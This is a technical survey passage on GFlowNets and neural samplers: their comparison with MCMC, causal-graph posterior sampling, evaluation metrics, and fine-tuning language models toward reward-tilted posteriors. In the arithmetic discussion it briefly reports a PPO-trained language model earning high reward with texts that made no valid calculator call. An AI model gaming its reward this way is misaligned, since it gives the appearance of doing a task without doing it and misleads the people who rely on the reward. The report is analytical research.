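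Comparing samplers by number of evaluations favors MCMC when evaluations take little time compared with the walk itself. *Diffusion Path Samplers via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) ran parallel tempering with 16 temperatures and 16 copies of each, for about 540 million evaluations. Each walk made about two million of these in sequence, and the whole run took much longer than the competing samplers. A network can process thousands of samples at once, but training also takes time. Rissanen and colleagues' new sampler used few evaluations but took more wall-clock time than parallel tempering.

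The evidence is thinner for discrete targets. *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025) compared a neural sampler with Metropolis–Hastings, the basic form of MCMC. Metropolis–Hastings was accurate on an Ising model with 576 spins but much worse on a Potts model with 256 four-valued sites. The neural sampler did well on both. The Potts model has fewer possible configurations, 2^512 against 2^576, so the size of the space can't explain the difference. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* also used Metropolis–Hastings as its MCMC baseline. The version that changes one site at a time worked best, but it is far from the strongest MCMC method. Gradient-informed moves or parallel tempering would be a fairer test.

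### Combining the methods

MCMC can find the modes while a network learns to sample from them. Rissanen and colleagues run parallel tempering only at the two highest temperatures and train a diffusion model at each. By comparing the two models, they extrapolate to a lower temperature, correct the new samples with importance weights and a little more MCMC, retrain, and repeat until they reach the target temperature. On Many-Well, this cut the number of evaluations from 8 million to 5.3 million at about the same accuracy. On a small molecule, it captured a rare shape better than the two-stage baseline but matched the overall distribution of shapes less well.

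*On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) uses a separate searcher to explore and trains the sampler off-policy on what the searcher finds. In one Many-Well experiment, two rounds of searching used 12 million evaluations and training used 8 million. The Particle GFlowNets of da Silva and colleagues can also run as MCMC after training, which takes less computation per object than building each one from scratch but gives correlated samples. Which method is better depends on the problem and the time available.

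The network can also supply proposals to MCMC. Suppose the untrained sampler in the worked example proposes {a}, {b} and {a,b} with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 at each step. The ratios of reward to probability are then 4, 8 and 6. MCMC always accepts a proposal with a higher ratio than the current hypothesis, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the new ratio divided by the old. It therefore accepts a proposed move from {b} to {a} half the time, and in the long run it visits the three hypotheses in proportion to their rewards.

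The collapsed sampler never proposes {a}, so a walk that uses only its proposals would settle on 40% for {b} and 60% for {a,b}. Adding small local moves fixes this, because the walk can then reach {a} by removing b from {a,b}. A hybrid should therefore keep some ordinary MCMC moves, even if the network seems reliable.

*Transformed Samplers with Variance Reduction* (2026) reports that training the network in such a hybrid took about 7.8 million target evaluations in one default run. The run lasted only three minutes because a GPU could process 256 points at once. Training took 24 minutes when each evaluation required solving a differential equation, and one sparse regression problem needed 610 million evaluations. Training on this scale is manageable if the reward is quick to compute but prohibitively slow if every evaluation takes a minute.

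### Choosing a method

For a single dataset, it makes sense to start with well-tuned MCMC from several starting points, and to add parallel tempering if the chains give different results. If the chains then mix well, there may be no reason to train a network. If we need far more samples than MCMC can easily produce, we can train one on the samples we already have.

An amortized network is the better choice when many similar datasets will arrive, or when a decision depends on calibration tests that would require hundreds of MCMC runs. If the likelihood is easy to simulate from, the network can learn from simulated datasets without searching for the modes of each posterior. A diffusion-based sampler suits continuous hypotheses, especially when the reward has a useful gradient. A GFlowNet is better suited to hypotheses that are structures with rules about which pieces fit together. The theory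 of continuous GFlowNets also allows mixed objects, such as a causal graph and the strengths of its arrows.

The choice is hardest for a single posterior over discrete structures on which MCMC gets stuck. A GFlowNet is worth trying if the good hypotheses share a pattern, preferably with MCMC samples in its training data. But the strongest benchmarks against parallel tempering used continuous targets, so they don't show how often a GFlowNet would do better on discrete ones. For causal graphs, the comparison also has to include MCMC methods designed for them.

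## Sampling causal graphs from data

Structure learning means inferring a causal graph from data on its variables. It suits a GFlowNet well because a graph can be built one arrow at a time, and statisticians already have scores for graphs that can serve as rewards.

### What the data can settle

The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows into it. Given a graph G and its parameters θ, such as the strength of each effect, the probability of one observation is a product with one factor per variable:

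P(X₁, …, X_d | G, θ) = product over i of P(X_i | parents of X_i, θ_i)

A graph alone doesn't fix the parameters, so to score it we average over them:

P(D | G) = ∫ P(D | G, θ) × P(θ | G) dθ

This average is the marginal likelihood. It penalizes unnecessary arrows because each one adds parameters whose possible values mostly fit the data badly. The integral has no closed-form solution for most models. The main exceptions are linear effects with Gaussian noise, which give the BGe score, and discrete variables with a suitable prior, which give the BDe score.

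Suppose the weather and the barometer from the earlier example agree on eight of ten days (four good and high, four bad and low) and disagree on two, once each way. With a BDe prior worth four imaginary days, one for each combination, the data are 2.2 times as probable under a graph with an arrow in either direction as under the graph with no arrow. If the three graphs start out equally plausible, the posterior gives 41% to each direction and 18% to no arrow. After 100 days in the same proportions, the ratio is about 25 million. The graph with no arrow then has almost no posterior probability, but the two directions still have about 50% each.

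Graphs that can't be told apart from observational data form a Markov equivalence class. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C belong to one class, because each implies that A and C are independent once we know B. The graph A → B ← C doesn't imply this, so data can distinguish it from the other three. The BGe and BDe scores are the same for every graph in a class.

Experiments can distinguish between graphs that fit the observations equally well, and so can stronger assumptions. Nishikawa-Toomey, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes*, note that observations alone identify the graph if effects are linear and the noise is either non-Gaussian or equally large for every variable. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2024) points out that prior beliefs about mechanisms can also favor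 one graph in an equivalence class. These results generally assume that every common cause of two measured variables is also measured.

### Building a graph one arrow at a time

Deleu and colleagues called their 2022 sampler DAG-GFlowNet. It builds a graph as follows:

1. Start with all the nodes and no arrows.
2. Choose whether to stop and return the current graph.
3. Otherwise, pick one of the permitted arrows and add it.
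4. Update the list of permitted arrows and go back to step 2.

The list in step 4 is a mask, a table with one entry for every ordered pair of nodes. It rules out arrows already in the graph and arrows that would close a loop. If the graph has nodes A, B and C and arrows A → B and B → C, for example, the mask blocks B → A, C → B and C → A, and the only arrow left to add is A → C.

The software keeps a table of which nodes are ancestors of which, because searching the graph for cycles at every step would take too long. When the sampler adds an arrow from X to Y, X and its ancestors become ancestors of Y and of everything downstream of Y. This update takes about d² simple operations for d nodes. The mask guarantees that every sample is acyclic, whereas some competing methods only make cycles less likely. In one of the team's tests, 1.5% of the graphs from DiBS, a variational method, contained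 a cycle.

Since the sampler can stop at any graph, the network doesn't have to learn flows. For a step from G to G′, which has one more arrow, the detailed balance condition becomes

R(G′) × P_B(G | G′) × P_F(stop | G) = R(G) × P_F(G′ | G) × P_F(stop | G′)

The backward policy removes one arrow from G′ uniformly at random. If we read {a} and {a,b} in the worked example as sets of parents of the outcome, the left side of the condition is 3 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 0.6, and the right side is 1 × 3/5 × 1 = 0.6.

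The loss uses only the ratio of the two rewards, which takes little work to compute. With the usual priors, log R(G) is a sum of local scores, one for each variable and its parents. Adding X → Y changes only the parents of Y, so

log R(G′) − log R(G) = score of Y with X as an extra parent − score of Y without it

All the other terms cancel, however large the graph is.

The network takes all d² ordered pairs of nodes as input, each marked as present or absent, and outputs a stopping probability and a probability for each new arrow. A graph with 50 nodes has 2,500 inputs. An ordinary transformer compares every input with every other, which would take 6.25 million comparisons per layer, so the network is a linear transformer, whose computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Training is off-policy, with some random steps and a replay buffer that also stores the score differences.

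The trained network serves only one dataset, and the same is true of the two extensions below.

### How well DAG-GFlowNet works

With five nodes, Deleu and colleagues could score all 29,281 graphs and compute the exact posterior, which they did for 20 simulated datasets of 100 observations each. The sampled probabilities agreed closely with the exact ones for arrows, directed paths, and membership in a variable's Markov blanket, the set of variables that screens it off from the rest.

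Larger graphs allowed only indirect comparisons. The baselines were:

- structure MCMC, which adds and removes single arrows
- Gadget, a newer MCMC sampler designed for causal graphs
- two bootstrap methods, which rerun an ordinary search algorithm (GES or PC) on resampled data
- DiBS and BCD Nets, which use variational inference

On 25 simulated datasets, each with 100 observations from a graph of 20 nodes and about 40 arrows, DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with all the methods it was compared with. It was still competitive at 50 nodes, but its results varied more, and the team suspected that the network was underfitting.

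MCMC that changes one arrow at a time mixes slowly. An earlier remedy was to sample orderings of the variables instead of graphs, but this favored graphs that fit many orderings, much like the path-counting bias. Gadget combines several later improvements, which makes it the most relevant of these baselines. DAG-GFlowNet performed about as well as Gadget but not clearly better, and the team compared accuracy, not running time. These experiments therefore don't support the claim in *From topology learning to graph generation* that GFlowNets often explore graph posteriors much faster than MCMC.

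The standard real-world test uses measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, which Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005 with a reference graph of 17 arrows. The next table shows results on 853 observations. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to reach the reference graph, and the expected SHD is its average over the sampled graphs. The AUROC is the chance that a true arrow gets a higher probability than a false one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

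| Method | Average number of arrows | Expected SHD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure MCMC | 10.96 | 22.66 | 0.508 |
| Gadget | 10.59 | 21.77 | 0.479 |
| Bootstrap GES | 11.11 | 23.07 | 0.548 |
| Bootstrap PC | 7.83 | 20.65 | 0.520 |
| DiBS | 12.62 | 23.32 | 0.518 |
| BCD Nets | 4.14 | 18.14 | 0.510 |
| DAG-GFlowNet | 11.25 | 22.88 | 0.541 |

All of these results are poor. A graph with no arrows would have an SHD of 17, better than every method here, and the AUROC values are barely above chance. The poor results may not be due to the samplers, since the linear model may be wrong for proteins, and Deleu and colleagues warn that the reference graph may be unrealistic or incomplete.

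Adding experimental data helped. With 5,400 discretized measurements from nine conditions, six of them interventions, DAG-GFlowNet reached an AUROC of 0.700 and structure MCMC reached 0.665. An earlier exact calculation of the arrow probabilities scored 0.816. If that calculation used the same prior, the gap means both samplers were some way from the true posterior.

DAG-GFlowNet also has the most trouble here, because large datasets make it harder to train. In the weather example, adding an arrow raises the log score by 0.8 after ten days, by 17 after 100 and by about 189 after 1,000. In a bigger graph, some steps raise the score by amounts like these and others lower it just as sharply, and the network has to fit them all. Shrinking the differences would make training easier, but the network would sample from a flatter distribution than the posterior. Deleu and colleagues suggested a gradual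 temperature schedule but left it to future work.

### Sampling the mechanisms as well

DAG-GFlowNet returns graphs without effect strengths, so its samples alone aren't enough to predict what an intervention would do. It also needs a formula for the marginal likelihood, which in practice restricted it to linear and simple discrete models.

Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues added the strengths with variational Bayes, in a method called VBG. It alternates between two steps. With the current distribution over strengths, q(θ | G), held fixed, a GFlowNet learns to sample graphs using the reward

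log R(G) = w × average of log P(D | θ, G) − KL(q(θ | G) ‖ P(θ | G)) + log P(G)

where the average is over strengths drawn from q. Then, with the graph sampler held fixed, a formula gives the best Gaussian distribution over strengths, and the cycle repeats.

Two shortcuts make VBG's distribution differ from the true posterior. First, the weight w should be 1, but the team set it to 0.1 to stop the sampler from collapsing onto one graph. This is roughly equivalent to counting 100 observations as 10. Second, all graphs share one set of strengths, with those of absent arrows set to zero. If a and b are correlated, the estimated effect of a should change when b is also a parent, but the shared strengths keep it fixed. The team suspected that this second shortcut biased the results.

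Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, instead trained a single GFlowNet, JSP-GFN, to produce both. It adds arrows until it stops, then draws all the parameters for the finished graph. The reward is

R(G, θ) = P(D | θ, G) × P(θ | G) × P(G)

which requires no integral, so each mechanism can be a small neural network. A graph without parameters is no longer a complete hypothesis, and the old balance condition doesn't apply. The new one compares two complete hypotheses whose graphs differ by one arrow:

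R(G′, θ′) × P_B(G | G′) × P_F(θ | G) = R(G, θ) × P_F(G′ | G) × P_F(θ′ | G′)

Here P_F(θ | G) is the probability of stopping at G and then drawing θ. Deleu and colleagues proved that if the condition holds for every such pair, the sampler produces each graph and its parameters in proportion to their joint reward.

The reward R(G, θ) factors into R(G) × P(θ | G, D), the reward of the graph alone times the exact posterior of its parameters. If the network draws parameters from that exact posterior, the parameter terms on the two sides of the condition cancel, leaving the DAG-GFlowNet condition. JSP-GFN can therefore learn the posterior over graphs without computing a marginal likelihood.

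A GFlowNet that samples a graph together with its parameters can train on random batches of observations. Once the parameters are fixed, the observations are independent, so a scaled-up batch gives an unbiased estimate of the log reward. DAG-GFlowNet has to use the full dataset because its reward uses the marginal likelihood, which does not split into a separate term for each observation.

JSP-GFN's weak point is that it draws parameters from a Gaussian, which has only one peak. The posterior over a neural network's weights has many, partly because swapping two hidden units leaves the network's output unchanged. The team suggests replacing the Gaussian with a more flexible generative model.

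### Rival results on larger graphs

The next table compares arrow probabilities with the exact ones for 20 linear datasets with five nodes and 100 observations.

| Method | Typical error (root mean square) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | 0.018 | 0.998 |
| BCD Nets | 0.215 | 0.819 |
| VBG | 0.237 | 0.816 |
| Bootstrap GES | 0.263 | 0.635 |
| Bootstrap PC | 0.305 | 0.570 |
| DiBS | 0.312 | 0.737 |
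| MCMC, joint moves | 0.357 | 0.067 |
| MCMC, alternating moves | 0.357 | 0.028 |

JSP-GFN's result is excellent. An error of 0.02 would hardly matter in practice, while an error of 0.2 could make a likely arrow seem to have only an even chance of existing. The MCMC walks are poor substitutes for a sampler like Gadget. They moved through graphs and parameters together, although we can integrate out the parameters of a linear model, and a reasonable walk over 29,281 graphs should do far better than a correlation near zero.

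For 20 nodes, the 2023 JSP-GFN paper reports that JSP-GFN predicted held-out data better than every other method on linear models and about as well as the others on nonlinear ones. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues found instead that, on linear models, VBG beat JSP-GFN at 20 nodes and JSP-GFN did poorly at both 20 and 50. They used effect strengths between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, while the JSP-GFN paper drew them from a standard normal distribution, which makes many of them small. They suspected that their larger data values made JSP-GFN's training unstable. The two papers share several authors, so unfamiliarity with JSP-GFN is unlikely to explain the difference. VBG fell behind other baselines at 50 nodes, and bootstrap GES, which doesn't use a GFlowNet, predicted held-out data best at every size.

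The largest graph in these papers had 61 genes and 3,660 possible arrows. JSP-GFN learned a distribution over this graph and its 61,671 parameters from 2,628 observations. Its loss on held-out data was about a quarter that of the better of the two MCMC baselines, the same kind that had failed on five-node graphs. This shows that training is feasible at that size, but it's very weak evidence that the samples came from the posterior.

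On the protein data, which had 4,200 observations, MCMC predicted unseen interventions slightly better than JSP-GFN. JSP-GFN's log probabilities also rose with the log reward, but not at the correct slope of 1. When the team retrained it on a random 100 of the observations, the slope was close to 1. Large datasets thus caused trouble for JSP-GFN as well as for DAG-GFlowNet.

Several later GFlowNet papers have gone back to smaller graphs. The software library *gfnx* (2025) includes structure learning as a standard benchmark, with 100 observations per dataset and an exact posterior for comparison. Niu and colleagues (2026) use 10 nodes, as does *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026), which also returns to the protein data. Papers sometimes use the same label for different graph densities, which can mislead readers comparing them. "ER2" means about 20 arrows on 10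 nodes in the work of Deleu and colleagues, but about 10 in the information-geometric paper.

A sampler at this scale can still be useful. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) trains DAG-GFlowNet on the protein data and uses its samples as the starting point for questions to an expert. Starting from these samples brought the final graphs closer to the reference.

### One network for many datasets

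The alternative is to train one network on simulated datasets and apply it to any new dataset. *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (Lorch, Sussex and colleagues, 2022) introduced AVICI, the best-known example. AVICI minimizes the forward KL on simulated graphs and data, so training requires only a simulator, not a likelihood. This is useful in fields such as gene regulation, which have realistic simulators but no marginal likelihoods.

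AVICI takes the whole data table as input, with a flag on each value that an experimenter set rather than observed. Its layers alternate between comparing variables and comparing observations, so the order of the observations doesn't affect the output, and reordering the variables reorders the output to match. The same network accepts tables of different sizes. Lorch and colleagues tested it on noise and mechanisms unlike those in training and on much larger problems. They report that it clearly outperformed existing algorithms, especially on simulated gene data, and that its uncertainty estimates were calibrated.

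What AVICI returns, however, is a separate probability for each arrow. For the weather and the barometer after 100 days, the correct probabilities are 50% for each direction. Drawing the two arrows independently gives the following:

| Graph | Posterior | Independent arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Weather → barometer | 50% | 25% |
| Barometer → weather | 50% | 25% |
| No arrow | 0% | 25% |
| Both arrows (a loop) | 0% | 25% |

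Half of the samples are graphs that the data or the rules exclude. AVICI's optional penalty on loops doesn't solve this. For two nodes, the penalty is the square root of the product of the two arrow probabilities, which is zero only if one of them is zero. Enforcing the penalty strictly would make the network certain of an arrow direction that can't be determined from the data.

*Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) presents a method for choosing informative experiments that still treats arrows as independent, so it cannot express "exactly one of these two arrows is present". The paper argues that the method captures dependencies between arrows because one shared network produces all the probabilities, but sharing the network only lets each probability depend on the whole dataset. The paper leaves a joint distribution to future work because of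 the extra computation.

*A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery* addresses this problem with the Bayesian Causal Neural Process, which outputs samples of whole graphs. The paper reports more accurate posterior samples than those from earlier networks of this kind. Of the amortized methods here, it comes closest to offering what a GFlowNet does, and it doesn't need retraining for each new dataset.

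Other work extends what such a network infers. *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations* (2024) amortizes inference of the causal mechanisms. Its method remained competitive with methods that fit each dataset separately when AVICI supplied the graph. *MetaCaDI* (2025) handles several datasets that share one graph but come from different, unknown interventions. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) estimates the effects of interventions when the graph is uncertain.

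The choice between the two approaches depends on how much we trust the simulator. An amortized network takes its prior from the simulator, so if real cells behave differently from simulated ones, we have no guarantee that its answer is right. A GFlowNet uses an explicit score for the data at hand, which we can inspect and dispute, but it has to search for good graphs from scratch for each new dataset.

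### Measuring the quality of a graph posterior

Most comparisons on graphs with more than five nodes rely on the expected SHD and the AUROC. Both compare the samples with the one graph that generated the data, but the sampler is meant to match the posterior, which should include many other graphs when there is little data. *Variational Causal Networks* (2021) acknowledged that even the true posterior wouldn't necessarily score perfectly on either measure.

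The expected SHD rewards overconfidence. If an arrow has a posterior probability of 30%, an exact sampler includes it 30% of the time and is wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A sampler that always leaves it out is wrong with probability 0.30, so it scores better by ignoring the uncertainty. The same is true of every arrow with a probability below 50%, which explains why sparse graphs do so well. On the protein data, BCD Nets had the lowest expected SHD of any method, yet 1,000 samples from it contained only two distinct graphs.

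Karimi Mamaghan, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery*, tested whether the usual metrics reflect how well an algorithm approximates the posterior. They ran five algorithms, including VBG, on linear models with five variables, for which they could compute the exact posterior, and scored the exact posterior on the same metrics. With five observations, the exact posterior scored worse than some of the approximations, and the metrics' rankings of the algorithms had little or no correlation with rankings by distance from the exact posterior. With 100 observations, the rankings agreed much better, particularly when the data could identify the graph.

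The metrics work best when one graph has nearly all the probability, which is when we least need a posterior. Many published tests use too little data for that to happen. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues point out that tests with 10 to 50 variables commonly use fewer than 100 observations, often just 50. Even the 100 observations that Deleu and colleagues used for graphs with 20 and 50 nodes are few for graphs of that size.

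One response is to compare equivalence classes instead of graphs, so that every graph in the true class gets a perfect score. *Tractable Uncertainty for Structure Learning* (2022) and *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) both do this. This comparison is fairer to methods that can't determine an arrow's direction. But a sampler that always returned "weather → barometer" would also score perfectly, despite missing half of the posterior. Comparing classes also doesn't address uncertainty due to scarce data. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues included such a metric in their tests, and it had the same weakness.

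The JSP-GFN paper also criticizes the expected SHD, and relies mainly on predictions of held-out data. These predictions depend on the parameters as well as the graph, but equivalent graphs predict passive observations equally well, so this measure also fails to detect a missing arrow direction. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues add that it tends to favor graphs with too many arrows.

*SVI-DAG* (2026) compares equivalence classes and adds a Brier score, the average squared difference between each arrow's probability and the truth (1 if present, 0 if absent). For the 30% arrow, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21 and reporting zero gives 0.30. Lower is better, so the honest report now gets the better score. But the Brier score treats each arrow separately, so it wouldn't distinguish the two columns of the weather table above.

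Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues recommend judging samplers on the tasks people use them for, such as choosing experiments or estimating causal effects. Suppose pushing the barometer needle would change the weather by 1 unit if "barometer → weather" were true and by 0 otherwise. Averaging over the exact posterior predicts 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 whichever graph is right. A sampler stuck on one direction has a squared error of 0 or 1, and 0.5 on average. *Tractable Uncertainty for Structure Learning* used a measure like this on graphs with 16 and 32 nodes, so this kind of measure is practical well beyond the sizes we can enumerate.

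*Joint Causal Structure and Cluster Discovery Using Variational Inference* (2026) measures the distance to the true posterior where this is feasible, but still uses a version of the expected SHD for larger problems. At intermediate sizes, it would be better to compare a GFlowNet's arrow probabilities with exact ones, which dynamic programming can still compute at 20 nodes if the sampler uses a compatible prior. This would test the 20-node results directly, without using the graph that generated the data.

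## Fine-tuning language models to sample explanations

A chain of reasoning that connects a question to its answer is also a hypothesis, made of words. Language models generate such chains one token at a time and can compute the probability of any text, so a single pretrained model can supply both the sampler and the reward.

### The text between a question and its answer

Write x for the question, y for the answer and z for the reasoning between them. Sampling z from x alone is easy, because a language model's training consists of predicting each token from the ones before it. Sampling z once y is fixed is hard. The target is the posterior

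p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)

The prior, p(z | x), is the probability that the model writes reasoning z after question x. The likelihood, p(y | x, z), is the probability that it then gives answer y. The model can compute both for any given z, but the denominator in Bayes' rule is the sum of their product over every possible z. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens. Sampling even the first token correctly requires similar sums, because each candidate's probability must be proportional to the sum of the same product over all texts that begin with it.

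Suppose a model can explain an outcome with only three texts, using the causes a and b from the worked example:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1/6 |
| "b" | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1/3 |
| "a and b" | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 1/2 |

After writing "a", the unmodified model adds "and b" one time in six, while a correct sampler adds it three times in four because the longer explanation makes the answer much more likely. We could instead draw explanations from the prior and keep each one with probability equal to its likelihood, but we would keep only 6% of them. If the answer had a probability of one in a million, we would need about a million draws for each explanation we kept, and we would have to start again for the next question.

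A text can be built in only one order, so the path-counting bias can't arise. One idea can still have many wordings, and the sampler treats each wording as a separate object. This isn't a problem when the prior comes from a language model, because the model already divides the idea's probability among its wordings.

### Posterior sampling with models of up to 6 billion parameters

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a copy of a pretrained model to sample from such posteriors, while the original stayed fixed and computed the reward. Their loss is a form of subtrajectory balance for texts that can stop after any token, so the network doesn't have to learn flows, as in the causal-graph sampler. For a stretch from the first i tokens to the first j, the condition is

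R(z₁…zᵢ) × P_F(zᵢ₊₁…zⱼ | z₁…zᵢ) × P_F(stop | z₁…zⱼ) = R(z₁…zⱼ) × P_F(stop | z₁…zᵢ)

In the example, going from "a" to "a and b" gives 0.01 × 3/4 × 1 = 0.0075 on the left and 0.03 × 1/4 = 0.0075 on the right. The reward for an unfinished text depends on how probable the answer would be if the reasoning stopped there, so every token gets feedback. The training texts came from the current sampler, a version of it with flattened probabilities, and a replay buffer.

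In the first test, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had to write a random integer between 0 and 100, so the target distribution was known to be uniform. Before fine-tuning, the model's outputs had a KL divergence of 3.37 from the uniform distribution. GFlowNet training reduced this to about 0.0001. PPO trained the model to write valid numbers, but their distribution remained very uneven because a policy gradient does not favor an even spread when every valid number earns the same reward.

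Another test was to sample sentences that were probable as a whole, by raising each sentence's probability to a power above 1. The usual shortcut sharpens each token choice separately, which gives different results. Suppose one first word has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely endings, while another has probability 0.4 and a single ending. Squaring the sentence probabilities gives the second word 82% of the total, but squaring the probabilities at each choice gives it 31%. With GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the GFlowNet found more probable and more varied sentences than diverse beam search, the best of the search methods tested. With five times as much computation, the baselines found sentences about as probable as the GFlowNet's.

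To test infilling, the team removed the fourth sentence from five-sentence stories. They trained GPT-2 Large on 900 stories and had it fill the gap in 100 new ones. GPT-4 gave the GFlowNet's sentences an average score of 3.4, compared with 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning and 2.4 for prompting. An automatic measure of similarity to the original sentence rose from 0.094 to 0.184. Neither score measures whether the samples cover the posterior, because a sampler that always wrote the same good sentence for a given story could do well on both.

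The next table gives accuracy, in percent, on two tasks with GPT-J. In the first, the model classified sentences from movie reviews as subjective or objective. The GFlowNet generated ten short reasons for each sentence, the model answered after each reason, and the majority answer was final. In the second, the model added and subtracted several numbers with a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time. It trained on 1,000 problems with answers and 50 worked solutions.

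| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 10 labeled examples | 64.3 | – | 71.4 |
| Reviews, 20 labeled examples | 69.1 | – | 81.1 |
| Reviews, 50 labeled examples | 89.7 | – | 87.7 |
| Arithmetic, 3 numbers | 72.1 | 30.6 | 95.2 |
| Arithmetic, 4 numbers | 19.6 | 13.7 | 75.4 |
| Arithmetic, 5 numbers (none in training) | 12.8 | 5.6 | 40.7 |

The GFlowNet's advantage on reviews had disappeared by 50 examples. Because the supervised baseline predicted the label directly, some of the earlier gain may come from writing reasons and voting rather than from sampling the posterior.

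The arithmetic gains are much larger, but the reason for PPO's failure is unclear. PPO found texts that earned a high reward without making a valid calculator call. Hu and colleagues argue that matching the whole distribution protects against a faulty reward. That can only be partly right, because an exact sampler would also produce these texts, in proportion to their reward. The GFlowNet may have avoided them partly because its replay buffer started with the 50 worked solutions. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that better sampling doesn't correct errors in the model's knowledge.

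### Rewards from a checker

Later systems mostly replaced the likelihood with a checker that scores the finished response. From here on, z is the whole response, including its final answer. A common objective in reinforcement learning is to maximize the average reward, r(z), minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model, π_ref, which researchers call the reference model. The best possible policy is then

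π(z | x) = π_ref(z | x) × exp(k × r(z)) / Z(x), with k = 1/β

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(k × r) in place of the likelihood. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference model is right 40% of the time. The target is then right 64% of the time with k = 1 and 99.95% with k = 8. As k grows, the target approaches the posterior over responses given that the answer is correct. Because all correct responses earn the same reward, they keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. With no penalty, a policy could put all its probability on one correct response and still earn the maximum reward.

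In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) trained language models toward this target with the log-variance loss, using 20 responses per prompt. Generating responses takes far longer than computing their probabilities, so three GPUs generated responses with a slightly outdated copy of the model and stored them in a replay buffer, while a fourth trained on the stored responses.

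On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, this raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters from 40.3% to 54.6% in 82 minutes. VinePPO, the only other method with similar accuracy, took nearly 50 times as long. An asynchronous form of direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons between responses, took about 1.5 times as long and scored 1.8 points lower.

Trajectory balance can in principle learn from responses of any age, but the math runs worked best with recent ones. They drew 95% of their training samples from the most recent batch and updated the model copies every two steps. On a summarization task, the summaries won 67% of comparisons when 40% of the samples were recent, and 82% when half were. So the main benefit of off-policy training here was speed, whereas for causal graphs it was finding modes that the sampler had missed.

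The team also lowered β during training, which changes the target. For the math problems, k rose from about 71 to 250, but wrong answers already had almost no probability in the target when k was 71. Summarization used a graded reward, and k rose from 1 to 20. If two summaries have equal prior probability and one scores 0.5 higher, it should appear 1.6 times as often as the other at the start of training and about 22,000 times as often at the end.

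### Learning the normalizing constant, then dropping it

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, moved to models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Their loss for one response is

w × (log Z_φ(x) + log[π(z | x) / π_ref(z | x)] / |z| − k × r̂(z))²

- Z_φ is a learned estimate of the normalizing constant, also called the partition function. A small three-layer network computes it from the prompt.
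- |z| is the number of tokens. Without this division, long responses caused exploding gradients.
- r̂ is the reward after subtracting the average for a group of eight responses to the same prompt and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The team set k to 15.
- w is a clipped importance weight, which corrects for responses written by a slightly older policy.

The baselines were PPO, REINFORCE++ and GRPO, a widely used method that samples a group of responses and reinforces those with above-average rewards. FlowRL had the highest average on six math benchmarks, but not the best score on every one. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 66.7% with REINFORCE++. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, another 7-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 1549 with FlowRL, compared with 1403 for PPO and 1314 for GRPO. FlowRL's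 results depended on the importance weights as well as on the change of objective. Removing the weights lowered its math average at 7 billion parameters from 35.6% to 26.7%, below all three baselines.

In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the learned partition function was useful. They replaced its output with random noise with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, on the six math benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

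| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5 | 27.1 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| FlowRL with random log Z | 36.2 | 44.7 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | 50.4 |

With the smaller model, noise worked as well as the learned value of log Z, probably because group normalization gives the rewards in each group an average of zero, which leaves little for log Z to correct. Multiplying the rewards by 15 then gives them a standard deviation of 15, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 hardly matters. The equivalence with variational inference also implies that, in on-policy training, a wrong constant in place of log Z doesn't change the average gradient. But with the larger model, noise lowered the score by 3.7 points, so the evidence that the learned value is useless is weaker there.

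GFlowRL removes the network and estimates log Z from the group of responses that training already requires, by averaging k × r(z) + log π_ref(z | x) − log π(z | x). It also clips the flow gap, the amount by which a response is out of balance, because a few extreme gaps can dominate an update. In a published FlowRL run, 55 of 421 training steps had gradients larger than a million, while GFlowRL's gradients averaged 0.07.

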